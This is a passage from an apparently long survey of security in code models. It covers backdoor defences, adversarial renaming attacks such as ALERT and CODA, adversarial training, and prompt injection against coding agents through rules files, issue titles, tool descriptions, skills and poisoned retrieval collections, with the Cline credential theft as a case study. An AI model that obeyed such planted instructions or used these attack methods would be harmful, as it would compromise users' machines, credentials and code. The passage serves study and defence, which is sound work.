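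$D$ is the root mean square difference between the two sets, and $\beta$ (1.5 by default) controls how strict the defence is. When the sets agree, $D$ is close to zero and the model follows the full request. When $D$ is 2, only 5% of the difference between the sets remains.

Yang, Hu and colleagues prove that a trigger can shift the scores by at most $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25 with the default $\beta$, because a stronger push also increases $D$. Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The proof assumes that the push equals $D$, but $D$ is an average over the whole vocabulary and the push may be uneven.

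The tests used three models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that was 5% poisoned. Without a defence, three attacks succeeded about 90% of the time. The method reduced the average success rate to 2.2% on one benchmark and 1.4% on the other. The best alternative on the first benchmark, having GPT-5 paraphrase each request, left a success rate of 24%.

The defended models' code passed functional tests at least as often, on average, as code from models trained on clean data. But that comparison used requests containing triggers, so it doesn't measure whether the defence worsens results for ordinary users. Two engineers checked 100 of the reduced requests and found that 80 were complete, 17 had minor errors and three had lost important information.

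The method runs the code model twice for every token, but a 7-billion-parameter model still produced 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card. Access may be a bigger obstacle, because the method needs the scores of all possible tokens at every step. Yang, Hu and colleagues describe a defender who reaches the model only through a programming interface, but commercial services often withhold these scores.

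### Backdoors that nobody planted

Natural backdoors, which arise in models trained on clean data, are a harder test for these defences. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported results for methods from all three stages. Besides the methods above, they included activation clustering, which sorts training examples into two groups by their internal representations and deletes the smaller group if it is small enough. These are the average success rates of natural triggers in defect detection:

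| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

The first four defences gave no consistent protection here or in code search, summarisation and repair, and some made the triggers more effective. Even the improvements may not be due to the defences, because Chen and colleagues found the triggers on undefended models and reused them on the defended ones. Filtering and DeCE require training a new model, and natural triggers usually work less well on models other than the one they were found on. The new model may also have triggers of its own.

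Filtering out poisoned examples can't help against natural triggers when no example is poisoned. The link between a variable name and an output comes from many clean examples, so a developer would have to rebalance the data to weaken it. DeCE has a related problem because it favours patterns that are common in the training data, and natural triggers partly come from such patterns.

Unlearning was the exception, reducing average attack success rates to 3.0% in defect detection, 3.5% in summarisation and 1.7% in repair. Performance on clean inputs changed little on most tasks, though the models lost 2.5 to 4.6 points out of 100 in code search. But the test used the same triggers that the models had unlearned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who found a different trigger could succeed almost as often as before.

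ScanNBT restarts its search for triggers several times and excludes words it has already found. In one defect detection test, the share of distinct words among the triggers was 93% with ScanNBT, compared with 21% with EliBadCode. A wider search finds more triggers for the model to unlearn, but the defender still can't be sure that none remain.

### Combining defences

Several defences work less well against attacks designed to evade them. Defenders reply that several layers of protection make attacks harder, because a trigger has to get past all of them and still work. Sun and colleagues' results give this some support. A word fragment that already appeared in 61% of Python functions looked natural but worked poorly as a trigger, as did other common patterns.

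Yang, Hu and colleagues recommend three layers of defence for safety-critical chips: their decoding method, functional tests of the generated design, and formal verification with a search for malicious circuitry. The malicious circuitry in their own experiments passes every functional test, so one of the other two layers would have to catch it.

Layering defences also increases false positives. Suppose a developer applies two filters, each with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and deletes every example that either one flags. If the filters' errors are independent, together they find 99% of the poisoned examples but delete 19% of the clean ones. If both miss the same kind of trigger, recall improves less.

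Adding a second defence can reduce a model's output quality without improving security. Training a CodeBERT model with DeCE had already reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues added ONION's input screening, the model's BLEU score on the Python task fell from 59 to 48.

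## Altered code at the time of use, and defences against it

Cleaning the training data doesn't stop an attacker who changes only the code that a finished model reads. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, set three requirements for an adversarial example. The model must get the altered program wrong after getting the original right. The altered program must follow the syntax of its language, and it must give the same results as the original for the same inputs. For a classifier $f$, a program $x$ and its correct label $y$, this means

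$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad x' \in E(x)$$

where $E(x)$ is the set of all valid programs that behave as $x$ does. Nobody can list this set, so attackers search only the allowed alterations, $T(x)$.

Because of the condition $f(x) = y$, researchers measure an attack's success rate only on programs that the model gets right without the attack. If the model has clean accuracy $A$ and the attack succeeds at rate $s$, its accuracy under attack is therefore about $A(1-s)$.

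Generation tasks need a different second condition, because a program has no single correct summary. Du and colleagues count an attack on a summarisation model as successful if the new summary has a BLEU score of zero, meaning its wording doesn't match the reference summary at all. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, attacked a model that predicts a function's name. They measured success as the share of the name's correctly predicted words that the attack turned into wrong ones.

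### What the attacker alters

Srikant and colleagues give the simplest example of a harmless alteration, in which the line

```java
int sum = 0;
```

becomes

```java
int xyz = 0;
```

If the attacker renames the variable `sum` consistently, the program still does the same thing, but a human reader and the model both lose a hint about the variable's purpose.

Attackers can also add statements or rewrite the program's structure:

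| Level | Typical changes | Drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Renaming variables, parameters or object fields | No effect on a model that first replaces names with standard placeholders |
| Added statements | Inserting unused code, or a line that prints a message | Large additions look odd |
| Structure | Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or swapping two independent statements | A short function offers few opportunities |

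These drawbacks have shaped later attacks. Chen and colleagues describe AdVulCode, a 2023 attack on vulnerability detectors that rewrites statements and so also works on models that ignore the original names. Some changes meet the definition only loosely. For instance, adding a line that prints a message preserves the program's behaviour only if the extra output doesn't count.

### Four ways to search

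An attacker can't simply change code at random. When Srikant and colleagues replaced random parts of functions with random words, the success rate was zero. Trying every combination isn't possible either. If a function has ten places to change and the attacker has 10,000 candidate words, changing one place gives 100,000 possibilities, but changing five gives

$$\binom{10}{5} \times 10{,}000^5 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{22}.$$

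Attackers therefore need something to guide the search. The main methods differ in what that is, and so in how much access they require:

| Guide | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Srikant and colleagues' attack | The model's weights |
| Queries | ALERT | The model's confidence scores |
| Reference programs | CODA | Training examples and the model's predictions |
| A substitute model | CodeTAE | A public model from which the victim's may derive |

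Srikant and colleagues' attacker has to decide which places to change and what to put there. They write a program $P$ as a sequence of tokens and give each token a switch $z_i$, which is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 if not. With $u$ as the replacement tokens, the altered program is

$$P' = (1-z)\cdot P + z\cdot u, \qquad \sum_i z_i \leq k$$

where $k$ limits the number of places (a variable that occurs several times counts as one place). Gradients show the effect of small changes, but a switch can only be on or off. The researchers therefore relax the problem and let each $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. Each replacement likewise becomes a mixture of words. A half-changed token isn't valid code, but the model turns tokens into numbers anyway and can process the mixture. The attacker follows the gradients to a good solution, then treats the values as probabilities and draws a real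 program from them.

The researchers improved the search in two further ways. They optimised the places and the replacements in turn rather than together, and they averaged the model's error over ten slightly different versions of each candidate, because the error otherwise jumps about too much for gradients to be a reliable guide. They tested the attack on 2,800 Python functions whose names the model had predicted correctly:

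| Method | Success with one place | With five places |
|---|---|---|
| Random place, random word | 0% | 0% |
| Random place, optimised word | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Optimised place and word | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with averaging | 30.3% | 51.7% |

Choosing well where to change the code raised the success rate by three to six percentage points, and averaging added another seven or eight. With changes in twenty places, the rate reached only about 60%, so the first few changes caused most of the damage.

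*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents ALERT, an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker uses a code model such as CodeBERT to predict each variable name as if it were missing, which produces names that suit the surrounding code. The attacker then keeps the 30 candidates whose internal representations are closest to that of the original name.

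The next step is to find the variables that matter most to the victim model. The attacker replaces one occurrence of a name at a time with a marker for an unknown word and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Adding up the drops for all occurrences of a variable $v$ gives its importance:

$$I(v) = \sum_{i \in \text{pos}(v)} \left( M(c)[y] - M(c_{-i})[y] \right)$$

Here $M(c)[y]$ is the victim model's confidence in the correct label $y$ for code $c$, and $c_{-i}$ is the code with its $i$-th token hidden. The attacker starts with the most important variable and tries every candidate name for it. If none changes the model's prediction, the attacker keeps the name that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next variable.

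This greedy search can fail because the best name for one variable may depend on the names of the others. If it does, the attacker runs a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of promising sets of names, makes random changes and keeps the sets that lower the model's confidence most. On defect detection with CodeBERT, the greedy search alone succeeded 49.4% of the time, and adding the genetic algorithm raised this to 53.6%.

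The next table lists ALERT's success rates and the models' clean accuracy. The last column estimates accuracy under attack as $A(1-s)$, where $A$ is clean accuracy and $s$ is the success rate. These estimates are slightly too low because the success rates exclude programs without local variables, which ALERT can't change.

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
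|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 63.8% | 53.6% | 30% |
| Defect detection | GraphCodeBERT | 63.7% | 77.0% | 15% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 97.0% | 27.8% | 70% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 97.4% | 8.0% | 90% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 90.4% | 35.8% | 58% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 89.5% | 61.5% | 34% |

The two defect detectors are equally accurate on ordinary code, but one gets twice as many programs right under attack. Neither model is more robust on every task. (The authorship results are the least certain, because that test set had only 132 files.)

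ALERT's attacker never sees the victim model's weights, but in these experiments it took candidate names from the same public model that the victim model was built from. A real attacker would have to guess which public model that was.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) presents CODA, which narrows the search for adversarial examples by using reference programs that the model puts in a different class from the program under attack. The attacker finds the model's second most likely class for the original program and collects similar training examples from that class as references. The attacker then makes the original look more like these references without changing what it does.

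In one example from the research, CodeBERT correctly classifies a function as sorting a list, with 96.5% confidence. The attacker then takes a reference program that checks for palindromes and changes the sorting function to use the same `while` loops and the same names, `t` and `len`. CodeBERT now classifies the sorting function as a palindrome checker, with 90.9% confidence. The attacker had to consider only the names in the reference program, rather than every possible name.

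Tian and colleagues tested CODA on three models and five tasks. CODA found 73% more errors than ALERT and 88% more than CARROTA, an attack partly guided by gradients. It took 197 hours, compared with 375 for ALERT and 291 for CARROTA. But its reference programs come from the model's training set, which is available to a developer testing the model but usually not to an outsider.

An attacker can prepare CodeTAE without the training data or access to the victim model. According to Chen and colleagues, the attacker needs only a public pre-trained encoder, the part of a model that turns code into numbers. A genetic algorithm searches for new names that mislead models built on this encoder. The attack relies on developers fine-tuning public models for their own tasks, which tends to leave many of the original model's weaknesses in place. Success rates ranged from 30% to 80%, depending on the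 task and model.

Causing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any wrong answer. This matters most in authorship attribution, where there may be hundreds of possible answers. In the 2018 attack by Meng and co-workers, 96% of attempts hid who had written a program, but only 46% made it look like the work of a chosen programmer. A year later, Quiring and co-workers achieved 99% and about 80%. For SHIELD, an attack from 2023, the figures were over 95% and 66%.

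### Success, queries and naturalness

These success rates are weak evidence of which method is best, because the papers use different models and data. Du and colleagues ran five black-box attacks under the same conditions. The five included ALERT and MHM, an older attack that picks new names at random and uses the model's outputs to decide which to keep. They attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on vulnerability detection, clone detection and summarisation.

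No attack did well on every measure. The attacks with the highest success rates usually needed the most queries and produced the least natural code. The code was most natural when a model predicted the new names from the surrounding code, and least natural when the names were random. The models also seemed easier to mislead in summarisation than in the other two tasks, though a summary that scores zero is a different kind of failure from a flipped label.

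Part of the conflict between success and naturalness is unavoidable, because an attacker who rules out every odd name also loses some names that would have worked. The conflict between succeeding often and using few queries depends more on how well the attacker searches. Du and colleagues found that changing names inside `for` and `if` statements was most effective. They used this to design BeamAttack, which tries the most promising statements first and follows several partial solutions at once. It succeeded more often than ALERT with fewer queries, and its code still looked natural.

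Du and colleagues measured naturalness by how closely the altered code resembled the original. Yang, Shi and colleagues had four programmers rate 100 short C functions on whether the new names looked natural and preserved the meaning, with 5 as the best score. Functions altered by ALERT scored 3.95 on average. Those altered by MHM averaged 2.18 according to the paper's introduction and 1.86 according to its results section. In one example, ALERT renamed a variable from `buffer` to `queue`, while MHM gave it a long name from an unrelated part of the software.

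Whether an attacker needs natural names depends on who else will read the code. Yang, Shi and colleagues cite a study of the large open-source projects Eclipse and Mozilla, where reviewers rejected 21.7% of contributions for bad names or broken coding conventions. An attacker who wants to get vulnerable code past both a detector and a human reviewer therefore has good reason to choose natural names, but one who only wants to hide who wrote a program may not care how it looks.

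### Newer models

The attacks above mostly date from 2018 to 2024, and they targeted small models fine-tuned for one task. Wu and colleagues tested the robustness of six larger models from 2024 and 2025. For vulnerability detection, they compared these with UniXcoder, a small model they fine-tuned on functions from the same collection as the test set.

| Alteration | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
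| Giving variables names that suggest a vulnerability | Little |
| Giving functions names that suggest danger or safety | Misled models of both kinds |
| Adding a risky library function but using it safely | Pushed some models towards "vulnerable" and others away from it |
| Adding a safety check that doesn't fix the flaw | Misled models of both kinds |
| Giving an unsafe function the name of a safe one | Little |

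The result for safety checks rests on only 22 C functions. The results for translation come from a separate test, in which Wu and colleagues rewrote loops, conditions and expressions before asking the models to translate the code:

| Model | Detection: average relative change in accuracy | Java to Python: correct before and after | Python to Java: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% | 89.1%, 83.9% | 79.8%, 75.2% |
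| o3 | −13.2% | 88.9%, 78.4% | 82.1%, 74.0% |
| Qwen3 | −14.0% | 88.0%, 76.5% | 55.8%, 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% | 86.2%, 79.6% | 80.3%, 74.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −18.7% | 82.4%, 76.0% | 74.6%, 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% | 85.2%, 73.9% | 79.5%, 71.6% |

These losses can't be compared with ALERT's higher success rates, because ALERT's attacker searches for the names that work best against one model, while Wu and colleagues applied a fixed set of changes. An attacker who searched for the most damaging changes might cause much larger losses.

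GPT-4o's first place in detection is also less impressive than it looks. Wu and colleagues note that its accuracy on one of the test sets was already low before the attack, so it had little room to fall. On C++ code, its accuracy rose under attack. All six large models were weak detectors, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66 on unaltered code, compared with about 0.85 for UniXcoder. UniXcoder lost only 6.1% of its accuracy, but it had the advantage of training on similar functions.

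In code translation, the large models lost less performance than older, smaller ones. The three that reason before answering (o3, Qwen3 and Gemini) lost more than the other three. Qwen3 did poorly in Java largely because it did not follow the required answer format.

A second translation test produced much larger losses, but some of its changes, such as deleting part of a program, alter what the program does. A different translation may then be correct, so these results don't measure robustness to adversarial examples.

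There is some evidence that search-based attacks can work on larger models. Chen and colleagues describe DeceptPrompt, which adds harmless-looking text before or after a request for code. An evolutionary search improves this text until the model writes code that works but contains a chosen vulnerability. The attack succeeded up to 62.5% of the time on open models such as Code Llama and WizardCoder.

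### Adversarial training

Of Chen and colleagues' three types of defence against adversarial examples, input modification is the largest, with five of the nine entries. It includes adversarial training, which in its full form is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\right]$$

The inner step finds the alteration that, given the model's current weights $\theta$, most increases its error. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The developer repeats both steps throughout training, so the alterations change as the model does.

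A method that takes less computation is to attack the model once, add the resulting examples to the training data and retrain it. The model learns to handle those examples, but they were chosen to exploit its old weights. If a developer teaches a defect detector to ignore one misleading variable name, an attacker can look for another.

Training on a fixed set of examples can still help. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned models on CODA's examples, which removed 74% of the errors found with CODA, 66% of those found with ALERT and 62% of those found with CARROTA. The protection extended to the other two attacks, though it was strongest against CODA.

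Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for realistic programs, so the result depends on how good an attack the developer uses in its place. Srikant and colleagues trained one model with an earlier attack, which picks places at random, and another with their own. They then attacked each model at one place per function:

| Training | Earlier attack | Their attack without averaging | Their attack with averaging |
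|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9% | 23.2% | 30.3% |
| With the earlier attack | 18.0% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| With their attack | 12.7% | 13.0% | 13.8% |

Training with the stronger attack gave better protection even against the weaker one.

CARROTT, the training method that goes with CARROTA, approaches the inner problem differently, by regularly adding new adversarial examples during training. On its developers' own robustness metric, it made models 5.3 times as robust on average, compared with 1.7 times for training with MHM's examples.

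RoPGen protects models that identify who wrote a piece of code. It adds training programs that imitate or disguise a programmer's style, and disturbs the gradients during training so that the model learns more varied features. On average, this reduced the success rate of targeted attacks by 22.8% and of untargeted attacks by 41.0%.

Gao and co-workers' defence, EverI, comes closest to the formula. They apply the allowed changes to a program repeatedly, collect every resulting version, and train on the one with the highest loss. In theory this protects against any attack that uses the same changes, but the number of versions grows very quickly, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes the developer left out. EverI protected models against attacks that rewrite code better than ordinary adversarial training did.

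In 2023, Li and co-workers compared five variants on summarisation and authorship attribution:

| Variant | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct mixing | Adds altered programs to the training data and treats them like any others |
| Composite loss | Calculates separate losses for original and altered programs and combines them |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains an already trained model further on adversarial examples |
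| Min-max | Searches for the worst alterations during training |
| Min-max with composite loss | Does the same, but keeps a separate loss for the original programs |

No single way of choosing examples was best for both tasks. Min-max training worked better when the researchers regenerated the examples more often, which takes longer. A composite loss improved robustness in min-max training, but treating all examples alike was better when the researchers just added the altered programs to the data. Examples that fooled the model helped far more than programs with arbitrary changes, and including many kinds of change was important. Adversarial fine-tuning needed only a few passes through the data.

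### Defences that don't fit the categories

SPACE also solves a min-max problem, but it alters the numbers that represent a name inside the model, called its embedding, instead of the name itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(e(x)+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of the program and $\delta$ is a small change to the parts that represent names. Because embeddings are numeric, the developer can find $\delta$ with gradients instead of searching slowly through possible names. However, an altered embedding may not correspond to any real name, so training may make the model robust to changes that no attacker could make. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT still became more robust to MHM and ALERT.

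Chen and colleagues classify SPACE under "additional models", although it uses no external network. They define this category as defences that use external networks, typically a detector that checks inputs before they reach the main model.

The second of the category's three entries is self-defence by prompting. Zhang and co-workers gave large language models examples of altered code or instructions for handling it, and also had the models write such instructions themselves. This reduced the success of attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Code Llama. The defence uses the same model throughout and changes only its input. The attacks came from smaller substitute models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who could query the defended model and adapt.

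The third entry, RADAR-Defense, replaces a suspicious function name with a new one based on a description of what the function should do. None of the three is a detector, so the category isn't coherent. SPACE belongs with adversarial training, and the other two would fit a category for defences that change the input at the time of use. The defence closest to Chen and colleagues' definition is an outlier-detection method, which they mention only because EverI outperformed it.

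SVEN, the only entry under model modification, fits its category no better. *Large Language Models for Code* describes how SVEN steers a code generator with continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that the model processes along with the user's request. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. One set steers the model towards secure code and another towards unsafe code. The training uses different losses for different regions of a program, so that the model can change the lines that affect security and still write working code.

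Chen and colleagues counted SVEN as a defence against adversarial examples, perhaps because the subtitle of the SVEN paper mentions "adversarial testing". In that paper, the term refers to steering the model towards unsafe code rather than making small changes to a user's input. Steering the model this way requires control over the prompts inside it.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training can make a model worse on ordinary code. The original program is itself one of the allowed versions, so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the ordinary loss:

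$$\max_{x' \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),\,y) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)$$

Weights that minimise a model's loss on unaltered code may not minimise its loss on altered code. For instance, a model has to rely less on names to resist renaming attacks, but names are often informative. Wu and colleagues suggest standardising names before the model reads them, which would stop renaming attacks altogether. However, CodeBERT became much worse at code search when Lu and colleagues replaced names with placeholders.

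The measured losses in ordinary performance are usually much smaller. Pour and co-workers retrained models on altered programs, which improved robustness by 23% on average and reduced ordinary performance by 3.6%. SPACE even improved results on ordinary code, as did a 2023 method that added reworded descriptions to the training data of code generators. This is probably because altered examples act as extra training data and reduce the model's reliance on accidental patterns. That benefit should shrink as the original dataset grows.

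Another option is to let the model decline to answer. Bielik and co-workers did this for a model that predicts variable types, and raised its robustness from 52% to 67% with an accuracy of 87%. Someone then has to handle the cases it declines.

Whether a given cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector has 90% clean accuracy and attacks on it succeed half the time. A defence lowers its clean accuracy to 86.5% and the attacks' success rate to 30%. If a share $a$ of all inputs come from attackers, the defended detector makes fewer mistakes overall when

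$$0.865\,(1 - 0.3a) > 0.90\,(1 - 0.5a)$$

which is true when $a$ is above about 18%. Few detectors face attacks that often. However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and an attacker will choose the flaws that do the most damage. If missing one of those costs as much as many ordinary mistakes, the defence is worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

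## Attacks through what coding assistants and agents read

A coding agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read, so text written by a stranger can lead to a deleted folder or a stolen password.

A map with only training-time and input-time attacks assumes a single input $x$, which the attacker changes to $x'$. An agent has no such input. At step $t$ it chooses an action

$$a_t = f_\theta(u,\ r_1, \dots, r_t)$$

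where $u$ is the user's request and $r_1, \dots, r_t$ are the things the agent has read so far, such as project files, web pages and the output of its own commands. The attacker usually controls only one of these and can't see the rest. The attack succeeds if any later action does the intended harm. Researchers therefore have to check what happened on the computer, because there is no correct label to compare the output with.

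Many projects contain an instruction file that tells agents the project's conventions, and developers often copy such files from the internet. In *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a case in October in which agents obeyed a planted instruction file.

Other assistants use retrieval-augmented code generation. A search program finds the examples in a code collection that most resemble the user's request and adds them to the prompt. Anyone who gets a flawed example into the collection can influence the code the model writes.

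Agents also read descriptions of their tools. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside programs and data. A tool's publisher writes its description, and the agent relies on it to decide when and how to use the tool. The agent may follow instructions hidden in the description even if the tool's code is harmless.

A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent to do a certain kind of job. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likens skills to the third-party packages that ordinary software depends on. It cites a count by the security company Snyk, which found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on one marketplace, or about 2%. That figure covers only how common malicious skills are on the marketplace. Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding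 Agents*, treat how often an agent acts on such a skill once it has one as a separate question.

### Three ways to sort the attacks

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 sources in January and classified attacks by three questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How does the harmful material arrive? (delivery vector) | In the prompt itself; in outside content such as repositories, documentation and web pages; through the protocol that connects the agent to its tools |
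| What form does it take? (modality) | Ordinary language; the meaning of code; images, sound or video |
| What happens afterwards? (propagation) | The attack ends after one interaction; it persists; it spreads by itself |

This scheme is faceted, like the one Hussain and colleagues use for triggers, but the answers to a single question can overlap. For example, a poisoned tool description arrives through the protocol and is also outside content.

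The scheme is also broader than its title. Maloyan and Namiot include XOXO under "the meaning of code". This attack alters an assistant's output by rewriting code without changing what the code does. The rewritten code need not contain any instructions to the assistant. XOXO is an adversarial example by the definitions in the previous section, and a defence that searches for hidden instructions would find none.

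Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, followed in March with a survey of 128 papers on agents of all kinds. They sort attacks by the attacker's access while the attack is running:

- An external attacker can only change material that the agent may read, including web pages, data and tool descriptions.
- A user-level attacker can write part or all of the agent's prompt.
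- An internal attacker can reach the model or the agent's stored memory.

A separate list of seven risks describes what can go wrong, from following the wrong instructions to leaking private data. The arrangement helps agent designers see which risks grow when an agent gets a new tool or a longer memory. It fits attacks prepared long in advance less well. Kim and colleagues attribute model poisoning to an internal attacker, although someone who released a corrupted model last year may have no access to the agent that runs it today.

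*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) counts individual attacks rather than sources. It identifies 284 attacks in 98 sources and sorts them into eight classes by the mechanism that makes them work. The largest classes are attacks on tools and their interfaces (70), prompt injection (57), and attacks through skills and other reusable components (51). The other five cover memory and retrieval, communication between agents, backdoors, the execution of code or computer commands, and the manipulation of an agent's goals. The paper also records where the attacker inserts the harmful material in each attack and what later activates it.

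Unlike most surveys in this field, theirs reports how well the coders agreed. Before any discussion, two coders chose the same class for 79% of 159 attacks (kappa 0.75), but this covers only attacks that both had recorded. One coder had found 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists, so agreeing on what counted as one attack was evidently harder than agreeing on its class.

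The same review is the only one of the three that links individual attacks to individual defences. It lists 452 safeguards and 660 links, and notes for each link whether anyone had tested the safeguard against the attack. Kim and colleagues match each type of defence to the types of risk it is meant to address, but this doesn't show whether the defence works.

### One incident in three classifications

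Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up an automatic assistant, built on Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on the project's GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the assistant could run commands. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that made the assistant run their code.

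The assistant had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the process that built the nightly releases. That process also held the credentials for publishing them. An attacker could tamper with the cache, wait for the next nightly build and steal the credentials.

Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* that he tried the first step on a copy of the repository and Claude ran the planted code every time. He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and made it public on 9 February after several attempts to get a response. Cline removed the assistant within half an hour. It then began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used a credential that was still valid to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another, harmless program.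 The altered version stayed available for about eight hours.

| Classification | Where the incident fits | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | Outside content in a repository; ordinary language; spread through a package system | The title also reached the model in the prompt itself |
| Kim and colleagues | Following the wrong instructions, then leaked credentials and unauthorised actions | Whether the attacker is external or user-level |
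| Truong-Le and colleagues | Prompt injection, with the altered release as a possible second attack through a reusable component | Whether to count one attack or two |

The first two rows are uncertain for the same reason. Cline's workflow copied the issue title straight into the assistant's prompt, so a stranger's text appeared where a trusted user's request normally would. A filter that checks only the files and web pages an agent retrieves would have missed it. Training a model to rank users' instructions above outside content might not have helped either, since the title would have looked like part of the request.

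None of the three classifications covers the cache step in much detail. That step is conventional hacking and involves no language model, but without it the injected instructions could have done much less damage.

The classification also depends on a probable sequence of events. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue assistant the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

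### How often the attacks work

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two popular coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 314 malicious instructions for Linux, based on 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods. They put each instruction into a project's rules file, asked the editor to tidy the code, and recorded which commands it ran.

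With Cursor choosing the model automatically, success rates on five projects in different languages ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. On one of the projects, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
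| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was easier to mislead than Claude in Cursor but harder in Copilot. A model's susceptibility therefore depends heavily on the editor it is used in, including the instructions and checks that the editor adds. Both editors are closed products, so the experiment can't show which of these additions made the difference.

In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded regardless of what the user asked for. The wording of the planted text mattered far more, with some versions succeeding almost every time and others hardly ever. A low success rate in another study may therefore reflect weak attack text rather than an editor that resists attacks well.

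Several choices raise these figures. The researchers let both editors run commands without asking, which they say many developers do, and counted an attack as successful if the editor ran any telling part of the intended command. Two people checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring 99% of the time, but about a tenth of the successful attacks had not run to completion. Each test ran only once, and the models date from the first half of 2025.

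In this study, attempts to steal data succeeded 56% of the time, the lowest rate among the 11 types of attack, and attempts to gain lasting access succeeded 63% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot misreport these rates as 84% and 41%. The 84% is the highest success rate for any project, and the 41% is the lowest for any combination of editor and model.

Attacks on retrieval cause subtler harm, because the model writes the code the user asked for but makes it insecure. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) took correct examples of Java and C code, added a chosen security weakness to each, and wrote comments that presented the result as safe. They added 85 such examples, covering ten types of weakness, to a collection of 12,053 clean ones, then asked three models to write code for the same tasks.

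All 85 examples ranked among the top three search results for the matching request, and the chosen weakness appeared in the new code 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The attacker in this study can't query the system or see any part of it, and has to guess what programmers will ask for.

For an outsider who publishes a flawed example and waits, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{collected}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{collected}) \times P(\text{weakness copied} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

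Gadey and colleagues put the examples into the collection themselves, which sets the first factor to 1. The second factor was also 1 because every example had a matching request. Their success rates therefore measure only the last factor, and an attacker who guessed the wrong tasks would succeed less often.

An earlier study, *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), compared attackers who know users' requests with attackers who don't. Seven planted examples were enough for an attacker who knew the requests, while an attacker who didn't know them had to plant a vulnerable counterpart for every entry in the collection to get a similar result on one measure of the attack's effect.

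Retrieval systems also often produce insecure code without an attacker. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) found that, on average, 61% of the code was secure with a clean collection and 51% with a poisoned one. The paper introduced CodeGuarder, a defence that retrieves relevant security advice and adds it to the prompt. Gadey and colleagues' attack still succeeded against CodeGuarder 40% to 71% of the time.

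### Six kinds of defence

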